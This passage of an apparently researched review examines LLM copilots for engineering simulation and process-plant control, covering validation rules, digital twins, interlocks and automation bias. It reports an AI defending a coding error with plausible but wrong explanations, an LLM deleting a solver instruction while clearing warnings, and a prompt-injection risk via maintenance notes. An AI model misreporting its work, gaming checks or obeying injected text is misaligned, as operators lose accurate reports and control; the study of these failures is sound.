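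The false loss appeared around the copper foil, where a real reaction would use up methane. A workaround that suppressed this term left the gas to spread only by diffusion, and the methane level fell to 27% of its inlet value. Both results looked like the effect of a real reaction. Switching off the reaction exposes both errors, because the methane level should then stay constant along the tube. In the corrected model, it differed by less than 0.01% between inlet and outlet.

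### An agent that defended its own mistake

Another false summit was harder to find. Carbon can settle only on bare copper, so growth must slow down as the foil fills up. The rate of deposition is

J = k pⁿ (1 − θ)^α

where θ is the covered share of the surface, p is the methane pressure, and k, n and α are constants of the reaction. Claude first left out the factor (1 − θ)^α. After adding it, it inverted the formula for gas density in a later revision, and the graphene covered 98.5% of the foil in half a second, about 200 times too fast.

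When the researcher questioned this, Claude explained it using the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast gas arrives. It explained the argument in more detail when asked again and reframed it the third time. The reasoning was coherent, but the cause was a set of coding errors that a person found by checking the model term by term.

The faulty simulation had converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was almost perfect. A rough estimate of the filling time would have exposed the error. Chiang and He divide the number of carbon sites by the deposition rate and get about 100 seconds. A rate they give elsewhere in the paper implies closer to half an hour, but the simulation's half a second is impossible at either rate.

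### An inlet velocity that survived 13 prompts

Silent drift is Chiang and He's term for a wrong value that passes unnoticed from one stage to the next. GPT set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 m/s. The correct value takes a few lines to calculate:

1. The supply is 100.5 cm³ of gas per minute, measured at normal pressure and 0 °C.
2. At the tube's pressure of 106.6 Pa and 300 K, this expands to about 1,749 cm³ per second.
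3. The tube's cross-section is 5.07 cm², so the velocity is 1,749 / 5.07 = 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s.

At the furnace temperature of 1,273 K, the same flow would move at 14.6 m/s, so GPT probably used the hot gas's density at the cold inlet. The check at that stage covered the shape of the flow but not its speed, so the error went undetected and remained for 13 more prompts.

Instructions from the scientific literature, such as which transport equation to use, reduced the prompts needed in the last stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude, but neither kind of error disappeared. The study follows one novice and one reactor, so it shows how these errors arise but not how common they are.

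### What newer systems leave to fixed code

*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a system that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage with the solver GEOS and limits what the LLM can get wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interprets the request and extracts the parameters. Fixed code then converts units, calculates the starting pressures and well settings, and writes those parts of the input file. The researchers added the components one at a time and tried each version 20 times.

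| Version | Valid input file | Accepted simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus code that corrects structure and references | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus code that calculates starting conditions and well settings | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A simulation was accepted only if it finished, passed the physical checks and matched the request. The LLM learned the file format from the documentation, but not the right starting conditions. The result covers only two problems, for which the researchers had already written the rules, so it doesn't show how the system would handle a problem without such rules.

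The system also restricts how an LLM may repair a file. During development, an LLM rewrote a whole file to remove some warnings and deleted the instruction that started the solver, so the program ended without calculating any time steps. In user-supplied files, the LLM may now propose only local edits, and a fixed program checks them. The LLM repaired three deliberately broken files this way with one edit each, though the researchers had chosen defects that the method could handle.

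In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) focus on information the engineer leaves out. They asked an LLM to model a compressed cube without giving any dimensions. It assumed a 10 mm steel cube compressed by 0.5 mm and returned a finished script. With the script's elastic material, the solver would report a stress of about 10,000 MPa, roughly 30 times what ordinary structural steel can take before it deforms permanently.

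MarkovSim first prompts the engineer for missing details, and the engineer approves a plan before the LLM builds anything in the solver, Abaqus. Each step must then run without errors and pass a physics check. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six benchmark problems, with a proxy agent in the engineer's role. In some of the physics checks, the LLM inspects an image of the model it built, which is weaker evidence than a comparison by fixed code.

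Specialised software of this kind may not be necessary for every task. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, gave 110 fluid-flow problems to a general coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 96.4% of them, compared with 88.2% for a specialised system. Without the solver's tutorials, the general agent solved 80.9%. Telling it to review its work before running the solver made no difference, which fits Chiang and He's experience with an agent that judged its own model.

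The scores depend heavily on what counts as success. For the 110 flow problems, the calculated fields had to match a reference. Several other benchmarks in the study accept any simulation that converges, and most agents scored 100% on those. On 15 problems for the commercial solver COMSOL, the best agents succeeded on five.

### What a verified back-end requires

Engineers have established procedures for checking a simulation, each of which catches a different kind of error. One is to run the solver on a problem with a known exact solution. Taverniers and colleagues did this with the GEOS solver, simulating a layer of wet ground that slowly compresses under a load as water escapes. The results were within 0.33% of the exact pressure and 1.07% of the exact displacement. This shows that GEOS handles the interaction between fluid and rock correctly in a simple case, but it doesn't show whether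 an LLM has set up another case correctly.

The known solution must also fit the model. Chiang and He required the gas in the middle of the tube to move at twice the inlet velocity. That factor is correct for a round pipe, but their simulations represent a flat two-dimensional section, where it should be 1.5.

Solvers divide an object into small cells, the mesh, and the result should settle as the cells shrink. Suppose a part bends by f₁ = 9.20 mm with 4 mm cells, f₂ = 9.80 mm with 2 mm cells and f₃ = 9.95 mm with 1 mm cells. The rate of improvement is

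p = ln[(f₂ − f₁) / (f₃ − f₂)] / ln 2 = ln(0.60 / 0.15) / ln 2 = 2

so the error falls to a quarter each time the cell size halves. The estimated result for infinitely small cells is

f₃ + (f₃ − f₂) / (2ᵖ − 1) = 9.95 + 0.05 = 10.00 mm

and the finest mesh is off by about 0.5%. If the LLM had entered aluminium instead of steel, the results would settle just as neatly at about 29 mm.

The time step needs the same test. In one simulation, Taverniers and colleagues made the first time step a thousand times longer and switched off a feature that stabilises the calculation. The simulation still passed every physical check, but its results differed from the original results by up to 8.57%.

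Conservation checks compare what enters a system with what leaves it or stays inside, so they can't reveal that the wrong amount entered. Finding that error requires comparing the inputs with the request. One request to Taverniers and colleagues' system was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then stop. The LLM wrote files that set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection. The mass balance was still correct because the stored gas matched the gas injected. At 10 kg per second until the simulation ended on day 3,650, the total injected would have been 12.5 times what the user wanted.

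Even checking the outputs for several physical effects doesn't catch every error. The researchers put seven errors into input files and skipped the input checks. Five stopped the solver or failed a check of the results, but the other two passed. In one of these, the layer that should seal the gas in had the permeability of the porous rock below it.

Validation also needs measurements, like those from the gold foils at Purdue. Chiang and He's corrected model conserves mass, but its reaction rates are estimates from the literature, and nobody has calibrated them on this reactor. GPT's initial rate constant was about 53 times too small to produce visible growth, and the corrected value was chosen only to be plausible. The model could help a newcomer understand the process, but its growth times shouldn't be used to set how long a furnace runs.

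The results of these tests apply only to the version of the model that was tested. In Chiang and He's project, GPT lost track of which file was current, and the researcher had to introduce version control before continuing. A company would need to record the versions of the solver, mesh, material data and input file together, and repeat the tests when any of them changes.

The tests also define the range in which the copilot may use the model. Taverniers and colleagues simulated a reservoir with three faults in the rock, and every check passed. But none of the 922 fault surfaces in the simulation slipped or opened at any saved time. The run therefore can't support advice about an injection rate that might make a fault slip, even though the software includes the equations for fault slip.

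### A power balance that does not add up

Jin and colleagues print a complete conversation about the 118-bus grid. The solver converged, the software rated the solution 7.2 out of 10, and the LLM's summary calls the convergence good. The same summary lists total demand of 4,242.00 MW and total generation of 3,868.39 MW.

In an isolated grid, generators must supply the demand plus the power that the lines lose as heat:

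generation = demand + losses

losses = 3,868.39 − 4,242.00 = −373.61 MW

Losses can't be negative, so at least one of these totals is wrong or incomplete. About 9% of the demand has no source. GridMind's design allows a mismatch of only 0.0001 in normalised units, or 0.01 MW on the usual scale for such grids, but the software displayed the result anyway.

The cause may be harmless. The summary lists 53 generators, while a table in the paper gives 54 for this grid. If the total omits one generator, the solver may have found a correct solution that the software then totaled incorrectly. The balance can't confirm or rule this out, but it shows that someone has to find the cause before using the numbers.

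The LLM flagged the gap and advised the user to check it. In a later conversation about the same grid, it flagged the gap again but still recommended capacitors and other voltage-support equipment around bus 117. It also reported that no single failure would overload a line, whereas the paper's main results give overloads of at least 137%. A fixed rule could have blocked the equipment recommendations until the balance was correct.

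### A fixed template or a new model each time

A template is a model that an engineer has built and tested in advance, with only a few inputs left open. The LLM chooses the template and fills in those inputs. If the LLM instead writes a new model for each question, someone has to test each one, which takes away much of the speed that makes a copilot attractive.

Taverniers and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small test with OpenFOAM, a fluid-flow solver, by simulating a column of water collapsing after a dam breaks. All ten cases passed with reference templates, while the pass rate with written guidance alone was 10%. Adding code that generated parts of the input raised that rate to 50% for smooth flow and 60% for turbulent flow. The checks covered file structure and whether the shares of water and air stayed within physical limits, so they don't show that the simulated flow was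 right.

Jin and colleagues' perfect score also came from stored grids. The score is good evidence that an LLM can start a prepared calculation, but it provides little evidence about whether an LLM could build a model of a real network from a utility's records.

The LLM can still pick the wrong template or enter a value in the wrong unit, and a mistake in a template affects every answer that uses it. If the inlet velocity of 14.6 m/s had ended up in a template, each later simulation would have started with gas moving four times too fast, and a surrogate trained on those simulations would have learned the same error. But an engineer who found the mistake would need to correct it only once.

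Having the LLM write a new model makes more sense early in a design, when no template fits and an engineer has days to examine the result. If the model proves useful, the engineer can test it, lock everything except a few inputs and add it to the templates. An operator who needs an answer within minutes should get one only from a template that has already passed its tests. If no such template covers the question, the operator should get a message to that effect.

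## How can a recommended action be checked before it is carried out?

A tested template can give the right number for an action that nobody should take. Suppose a copilot correctly calculates that more cooling water would lower the pressure in a distillation column. The advice is useless if the cooling valve is already fully open. The operator may also lack the authority to make the change, or the change may upset another part of the plant and cause a trip, in which automatic protection shuts the plant down.

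A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee good advice. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an LLM that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor but can still recommend an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. An LLM that can't tell what is wrong may still give good advice, such as to hold the plant steady and check an instrument.

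Software can test an action against fixed rules or simulate its effects. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of each method. Rules can confirm in almost no time that a pump exists and that the plant may switch to it, but they don't show that a permitted temperature target can't be reached because the cooling has no capacity left. A simulation does show this, but it takes longer and depends on an accurate model.

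### The ADMIT rules

ADMIT stands for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions. The LLM has to submit a structured record with each recommendation, and fixed code checks the record in five steps:

- T0: Is the record complete, and do its references point to real equipment and rules?
- T1: Does trusted, current evidence support the action?
- T2: Does the record identify the relevant hazard?
- T3: Do the LLM's authority, the plant's operating mode and the procedures allow the action?
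- T4: Does a projection of the plant's response stay within safe limits?

A record that fails any step gets no score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for missing evidence. Advice to hold, verify or escalate can pass, and is sometimes the only advice that does.

Misra and colleagues define three levels of authority. At the lowest level, the LLM may explain and recommend checks but may not give instructions to change the plant. At the middle level, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, and at the highest it may act within a fixed range. The LLM can't move up a level by arguing that the situation demands it.

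The verdicts depend on the rules that engineers write for each plant. If the engineers leave out a procedure or enter a wrong limit, the code will apply that mistake consistently. *ADMITBench* supplies rules for two simulated process units but no test results for any LLM.

### A simulated acetone plant

In *OperAItor*, two of the framework's four authors tested it in a larger simulation (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026). The simulated plant converts isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. Eight controllers keep temperatures, pressures and levels at their targets, and five of the pumps have a standby. The plant also has 22 alarms and 11 interlocks (automatic protective functions), six of which stop the plant.

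When monitoring software detects a fault, other software ranks the likely causes and retrieves the related equipment and possible actions. The LLM can then propose up to three commands. It can change a controller's target or the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. The simulator executes accepted commands without human approval, so this tests an autonomous agent rather than a copilot. The checks would work the same way on advice to an operator.

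Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of validating an LLM's proposed actions. Before validation, every proposal must pass a basic check that the command exists and its values are in the permitted range. The LLM gets up to four attempts per decision.

| Validation | What it requires | If no attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | Not applicable |
| LLM judge | Approval from a second call to the same LLM | No new action |
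| Digital twin | A 30-minute simulation in which the plant recovers | The best attempt, if it beats doing nothing |
| Fixed rules | ADMIT steps T0 to T3 | No new action |
| Rules and projection | ADMIT steps T0 to T4, with a 30-minute simulation | No new action |

Ten of the 20 scenarios contain one fault and ten contain two or three. The faults include failed pumps, a stuck heater, a biased pressure sensor, a loss of cooling in the condenser and a leak in the drum that collects the condensed liquid. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

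Vyas and Mercangöz also estimated the economic loss from the faults at $399,000 across the 20 scenarios. About 90% of this comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the dollar figures give little information beyond the number of stops.

### One failed pump, check by check

The reflux pump returns part of the condensed liquid to the top of the column. In one scenario it fails, and the column starts to run dry. Without intervention, an interlock stops the plant 6.9 minutes later. The obvious response is to start the standby pump, and under the full set of rules that recommendation would go through these checks:

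1. The basic check confirms that the pump has a standby and that the LLM may use the start command.
2. T0 confirms that the record is complete.
3. T1 looks for the cited evidence, such as the failed pump's status, in a log that software compiles from plant data. The LLM's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence.
4. T2 confirms that the record names the hazard, which here is too little liquid in the column.
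5. T3 confirms that the LLM has the authority to start a pump in the current operating mode and that the record includes the required procedure steps.
6. T4 simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the standby pump. Without it, the plant trips within minutes.

The command then goes to the plant, where an active interlock can still override it.

All six checks assume that the standby pump works, and in the simulation it always does. In a real plant, a mechanic might have dismantled it that morning. If nobody had updated the equipment records, the rules would accept the action and the simulation would predict a recovery.

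*AI for Control Systems*, a proposal for a control-room copilot from the German research centre DESY, proposes testing each recommendation against fixed rules and, where possible, a digital twin. It describes a real two-day outage in which a fibre-optic cable was cut and the backup line turned out to have the wrong capacity. So far, DESY's prototypes generate and check only astronomy software and data models, not actions in a plant.

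A harmful action can also satisfy the rules. In another *OperAItor* scenario, the drum was leaking and GPT-5 nano, without validation, lowered the drum's level target. The controller drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes instead of 46. T0 to T3 don't predict physical effects, so a properly documented request of this kind could pass. A 30-minute simulation would show the drum running empty. With the digital twin, the system chose a lower feed rate and a higher temperature target at the top of the column, and the plant kept running.

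### What validation added

Vyas and Mercangöz tested four LLMs under a protocol in which each LLM made one decision per fault episode, and another only if a new top-priority alarm appeared or another pump failed. They also tested GPT-5 nano under an earlier protocol in which it could act every five minutes while a fault persisted. The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

| LLM | None | LLM judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Rules and projection |
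|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

For the first three models, most of the improvement came from having an agent that acted, whether or not its actions were validated. The paper's abstract reports that validated configurations of these models reduced the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8, which is true under the later protocol. However, each model had only seven stops without any validation. Of their 12 validated combinations, nine also had seven stops, two had fewer and one had more.

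The scenarios explain much of this. Eight of the 18 stops that occur without an agent involve a failed pump but no leak or loss of condenser cooling, and starting the standby pump usually prevents them. Three more develop over hours. The remaining seven involve a leaking drum or a loss of condenser cooling, and most configurations failed to prevent them. These are probably the seven stops that the larger models shared.

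Many real plants start a standby pump automatically when the first one fails. Vyas and colleagues advise against using an LLM where fixed rules already cover the problem. *OperAItor* doesn't compare the agents with a plant that has automatic pump starts, so its baseline of 18 stops probably makes the LLMs look more useful than they would be in such a plant.

Validation helped more when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly. Checking its actions with either the digital twin or the fixed rules reduced its stops from nine to five. This may be because an agent that intervenes every five minutes has more opportunities to do damage. However, the two protocols also differ in how they diagnose faults and explain rejections, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

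The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved most, from 13 stops to 7 with fixed rules. Blocking bad actions doesn't explain most of that gain, because without validation the model took no action in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. With the fixed rules, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes in all four. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the record and getting specific feedback on it may have guided the model to a usable command. The versions with rules also used an LLM for planning, which may have contributed.

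Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily disappear or reverse in a second run. Only Llama and GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions had larger reductions, of up to six and four stops compared with no validation. All four LLMs are also small models that were no longer new in 2026.

### The cost of rejecting a good action

A validator that rejects everything would block every harmful action, but the plant would again stop in 18 scenarios. With Qwen3 8B, validating with the fixed rules led to one more stop than not validating, and the estimated savings fell from $235,000 to $209,000.

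The rules often rejected a proposal because of errors in its record, such as procedure steps listed in the wrong order or cited evidence that wasn't in the trusted log. After four failed attempts, the system sent no new command, even if the proposed action would have saved the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz don't count how many rejected actions would have helped. A developer could find out by running each rejected action through the simulator afterwards.

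The digital twin had a similar problem with a different cause. It tested for full recovery within 30 minutes, and under the earlier protocol GPT-5 nano's first proposal passed in only 3% of decisions. Even when no proposal passed, the twin could still send the best attempt to the plant if it was better than doing nothing.

The projection in T4 is less forgiving. For each monitored quantity with an upper limit, it calculates a margin:

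margin = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

where s is the projected value, s₀ the normal value and L the limit. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. T4 rejects an action if it reduces the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing.

For example, the column's normal pressure is 1.0 bar and the plant stops at 1.35 bar. Suppose the pressure would peak at 1.21 bar without the action and 1.30 bar with it, and no other quantity is closer to its limit. The margin is 0.14/0.35 = 0.40 without the action and 0.05/0.35 = 0.14 with it. T4 rejects the action because the margin falls by 0.26, even though the pressure would stay below the limit.

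T4 also rejects any action if the projection crosses a limit afterwards, even if the plant would cross it sooner without the action. It would reject a change that delays a trip from minute 10 to minute 25, although the extra 15 minutes could help an operator. The digital twin ranks the later trip as better. Such rejections may be one reason why adding the projection to the fixed rules produced more stops in three of the five comparisons and fewer in only one.

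Vyas and Mercangöz also tested the rules on predefined proposals that were meant to be inadmissible. The rules blocked them in 12 of 20 cases, including four attempts to bypass a protective function. The paper doesn't explain the other eight cases. Those proposals may have been acceptable in those scenarios, or the rules may have missed them.

### An LLM as the judge

The LLM judge received the proposed commands, the plant's readings, the diagnosis and a list of written criteria. It could assess whether an action was likely to help but could not calculate its effects. Under the later protocol, GPT-5 nano had one fewer stop with the judge than without validation. The number was unchanged for Qwen3 and Mistral, and Llama had two more. When GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, it also had two more stops with the judge.

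In the runs with repeated decisions, the judge approved some actions that preceded a trip and rejected others that might have helped. The same model proposed and judged each action, which was also a weakness of Freeman and colleagues' prompting tests.

Giving the LLM more information didn't reliably help either. In six selected scenarios that had gone wrong, Vyas and Mercangöz added control-loop details, an operating manual and process descriptions. GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still sometimes proposed returning more liquid to the column while the drum was running empty. A stronger LLM might be a better judge, but its approval still wouldn't be based on a calculation of the physics.

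### A twin identical to the plant

The digital twin in *OperAItor* was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including every active fault, which is an advantage no real twin has. When the plant's drum leaked, the twin's drum leaked at the same rate, whether or not the diagnosis had identified a leak.

A real twin has to estimate the plant's condition from its sensors. The rule-based diagnosis in *OperAItor* ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. In the other six, a twin using the top-ranked diagnosis would have simulated a fault that wasn't there. A twin that didn't simulate the leak could have predicted that lowering the drum's target level was harmless.

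The plant simulation was also paused while the software worked. With the digital twin, GPT-5 nano took an average of 118 seconds per decision and Mistral took 405 seconds (6.75 minutes). With the fixed rules, GPT-5 nano took 28 seconds. The plant stops 6.9 minutes after the reflux pump fails, so an average Mistral decision would have used almost all of that time if the simulation had kept running.

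When GPT-5 nano used the twin, running the simulation took about 80% of its decision time. A surrogate model could be much faster, but its forecast errors can grow with each step, as Chen and colleagues found for the tilting wing. Its training data would also have to cover faulty equipment, and most surrogates are trained on normal operation.

A thirty-minute simulation may be too short to show the harm an action causes. When the reactor's hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, GPT-5 nano repeatedly reduced the feed rate and changed the pressure target. Almost four hours into the scenario, after the vent had recovered, the plant shut down because the drum ran low. *From Detection to Action* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, also tests actions in simulation before execution. For slow changes, Vyas and colleagues recommend continuing to compare the prediction with the plant's behaviour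 after the action begins.

For some faults, no single action is worth approving. In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated the available single actions and found none that kept the plant within its safe limits. A combination of actions might still work. If none does, the right advice is to escalate the problem or shut the plant down in a controlled way, because suggesting more new settings would waste the operator's remaining time.

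### Checking railway data against formal rules

Fixed rules work best when engineers can state exactly what is allowed and have time to run the check. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes such a case at Clearsy, a French safety-software company. The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on data about speed limits, gradients and the positions of balises, which are transmitters between the rails. In 2019 a high-speed train in France went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. Accident investigators then recommended using formal proof tools, among other methods, when evaluating how ETCS data are validated.

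In Clearsy's system, the LLM Claude drafts the rules as logical formulas, which engineers review. One rule requires two balises in the same group to be at least 5 m apart. A solver then checks every relevant item in the track data against each formula and lists any violations.

Lecomte and Germain first tried 42 rules on a track layout with deliberate errors. Seven rules found violations, all of them planted, and 28 found none. The other seven had nothing to check, for example because the layout contained no item of the relevant type. The solver reports these cases separately from passes. A copilot's checks should do the same, so that a missing temperature reading doesn't count as a safe temperature.

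The whole run took about five minutes, which is acceptable because track data don't change during that time. On a more realistic database, the team had checked only three rules at the time of writing and found no violations.

The system covers only part of the railway specifications. Lecomte and Germain extracted 147 rules from them, of which 43 can be checked with the available track data. They had written 22 of those 43, or 15% of all 147, along with 60 consistency rules of their own. An LLM's mistake can go unnoticed if it violates a rule that nobody has written yet. A badly written rule can also let a mistake through, so a person must compare each rule Claude drafts with the specification.

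In the one rejection the paper documents in detail, a train simulator rejected a scenario file written by Claude because two checksums were missing. This kept an invalid file out of the project, but it doesn't show that the rules would stop a dangerous speed limit. Reviewers and software caught other mistakes in Claude's drafts, including distance rules that were too broad, but the paper gives no count.

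Clearsy has so far used the LLM to build the checking system. Lecomte and Germain have also proposed, but not yet tested, a copilot that would let an engineer ask for a change in plain language. The solver would check the affected rules before the change took effect.

### A nuclear safety gate without a reported test

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complicated check for nuclear control rooms. The system links written procedures to the buttons and screens that operators must use. One component simulates how long an operator would need for each step, and another uses an LLM to estimate the chance of human error. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. The system may help with on-screen navigation if the risk is low, but if the risk is high it may only make a suggestion, which the operator must approve.

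The gate's inputs mainly describe the operator's situation, such as workload, confusion and time pressure. None of them predicts what an action would do to the reactor, so a wrong action that is easy to perform could receive a low risk score. Such a gate could complement the checks in *OperAItor* but couldn't replace them.

Xiao and colleagues recruited three graduate students for a shutdown exercise on a reactor simulator and collected about three hours of data. They report that the system identified the initial fault, matched procedure steps to screen positions and produced estimates of time and workload that agreed with the students' behaviour and questionnaires.

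According to the abstract, the system can also "dynamically constrain unsafe autonomous recommendations", but the results include no trial in which the gate received an unsafe recommendation and blocked it. Speed could also be a problem, since estimating the chance of human error takes up to 150 seconds.

### Why the protective system must stay independent

Even a good validator will sometimes approve a harmful action. A safety instrumented system is separate protective equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. In *OperAItor*, the interlocks represent this system. The LLM can't change their limits or switch them off, and their commands override those of the controllers and the LLM.

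The interlocks also don't use the readings that the controllers and the LLM rely on. In one scenario, a faulty sensor reports a reactor pressure 1.2 bar too low. The controller acts to keep the reading at the normal 3.0 bar, which would bring the real pressure to 4.2 bar. The LLM would receive a normal reading, as would an interlock that used the same sensor. The simulated interlock responds to the real pressure instead, so it stops the heating and opens the vents at 4.0 bar.

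Real protective systems need their own sensors for this, and those can also fail. The benefit comes from making the checks and the protective system unlikely to fail together. Suppose the checks miss one harmful recommendation in 100, and the protective system fails to respond to one dangerous condition in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail for one harmful recommendation in 100,000. If a shared sensor disables both in one case in 1,000, they fail together at least 100 times as often.

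The same reasoning applies to software and network connections. Vyas and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the LLM in text it reads, such as a maintenance note. If the LLM could change a trip limit, whoever wrote the note might be able to change it too. They therefore recommend never giving the LLM authority to execute actions and keeping a clear boundary between office and plant networks.

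Independence doesn't guarantee that the protective equipment will work. For example, if the hydrogen vent is blocked, an interlock's command to open it won't release any more gas. The limits in *OperAItor* are also assumptions for the simulation, not the result of a formal hazard study.

The protective system doesn't justify weaker checks on a copilot. It can prevent an accident after bad advice, but often only by shutting down the plant. Each additional shutdown is also another time the protective equipment has to work.

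## How much can human review catch?

A protective system acts only once the plant has crossed a limit. Before that, someone has to read the copilot's advice and decide whether to follow it, and developers often present this person as the main safeguard against wrong advice. To catch a mistake, the reviewer needs information that didn't come from the copilot, the competence to interpret it, enough time, and the authority to reject the advice.

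Ordinary factories don't always give reviewers what they need to check advice. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024), in *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, tested voice and chat assistants at two European detergent factories over two years. One operator said the standard work instructions dated from 2003 or 2004, so anyone who checked advice against them might have rejected a correct setting. Some operators said that running the line left them no time for reports, though managers often saw them idle. When the researchers installed a tracking camera, somebody covered it with a sticker. The researchers suspect that workers may not feel safe opposing a new tool openly, and such workers might also hesitate to refuse its advice.

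### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, for example by opening a valve that should stay closed. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, such as an overloaded power line that a copilot left out of its summary.

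People who are normally careful make these errors too. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are most likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to deal with at once. An operator facing dozens of alarms is in that position. The paper adds that an LLM's fluent explanations make its advice more credible than that of older automated systems.

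The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The participants weren't engineers, but an operator who has to open a second program to check a number has the same reason to skip the check.

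### Experiments with industrial users

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared an LLM chat assistant with an ordinary dashboard. They assigned each of 134 industrial decision-makers to one of the two interfaces and gave them three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The chat users reported less mental workload and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface led to consistently better decisions.

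Figliè and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system in future, which does not measure how often they accept a wrong recommendation. Participants did not favour relying on the chat assistant alone for later decisions. The researchers recommend combining chat with a graphical overview and evidence that users can check.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested support for operators in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One group had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. Another had these plus AI software, not based on an LLM, that detected faults early and listed recovery steps.

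In two simpler scenarios, involving a tank's pressure control and its nitrogen supply, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster. In the third, the reactor was close to overheating and many alarms went off at once. The only statistically significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The researchers made ten comparisons in this scenario. If these were independent and the AI had no effect, at least one would appear significant about 40% of the time.

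Prioritising the alarms seems to have helped more in the alarm flood. The group with prioritised alarms let the reactor reach its critical temperature alarm less often than a group without them (p = 0.034).

The AI's recovery steps were a shortened version of the plant's own procedures, so the experiment tested the benefit of sound advice. Neither this study nor the one by Figliè and colleagues gives the share of wrong advice that an engineer or operator would accept. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), which examines faulty LLM explanations of a software agent's behaviour, assumes that a well-written but wrong explanation would mislead an operator, but acknowledges that it did not test this.

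### How often pathologists gave up a right answer

In a medical study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were less accurate.

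The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all assessments. Many of those assessments came with good advice, so the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted must be higher. A better measure appears in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on drones. It records each operator's decision before and after the advice and calculates the relative positive self-reliance, which amounts to

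RSR = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all right answers that met wrong advice

The 38 switches in the pathology study don't determine the RSR, because it also depends on how many right answers the AI contradicted. If the AI contradicted 100, the experts would have kept 62 of them, for an RSR of 62%. If it contradicted 200, they would have kept 162, for an RSR of 81%.

Expertise seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for process engineers reviewing advice about a plant they know, but it may not apply when they have just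 moved to a new one.

### Loss of skill

A copilot can also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Amazu and colleagues describe how operators lose track of a plant's condition during long periods of watching automation, then have to step in suddenly when it fails. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on knowledge work in which fluent help from an LLM gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. A reviewer affected this way would wrongly believe they could judge the copilot's advice.

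Plants may have less expertise than they once did. In a trade-press column on instrumentation.co.za, the process engineer Gavin Halse writes that many experienced operators had retired by 2026, leaving fewer and less experienced people under more production pressure. He warns that engineers short of time can hand their critical thinking over to a tool, which he calls "cognitive surrender". This is one engineer's opinion. Participants in the detergent factories expected novices to benefit most from an assistant, and novices are also the least likely to spot a bad answer.

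A plant could track whether its operators are becoming less reliable reviewers by having them handle some simulated faults without the copilot each year and checking whether their results get worse.

### A small-reactor testbed with GPT-4o

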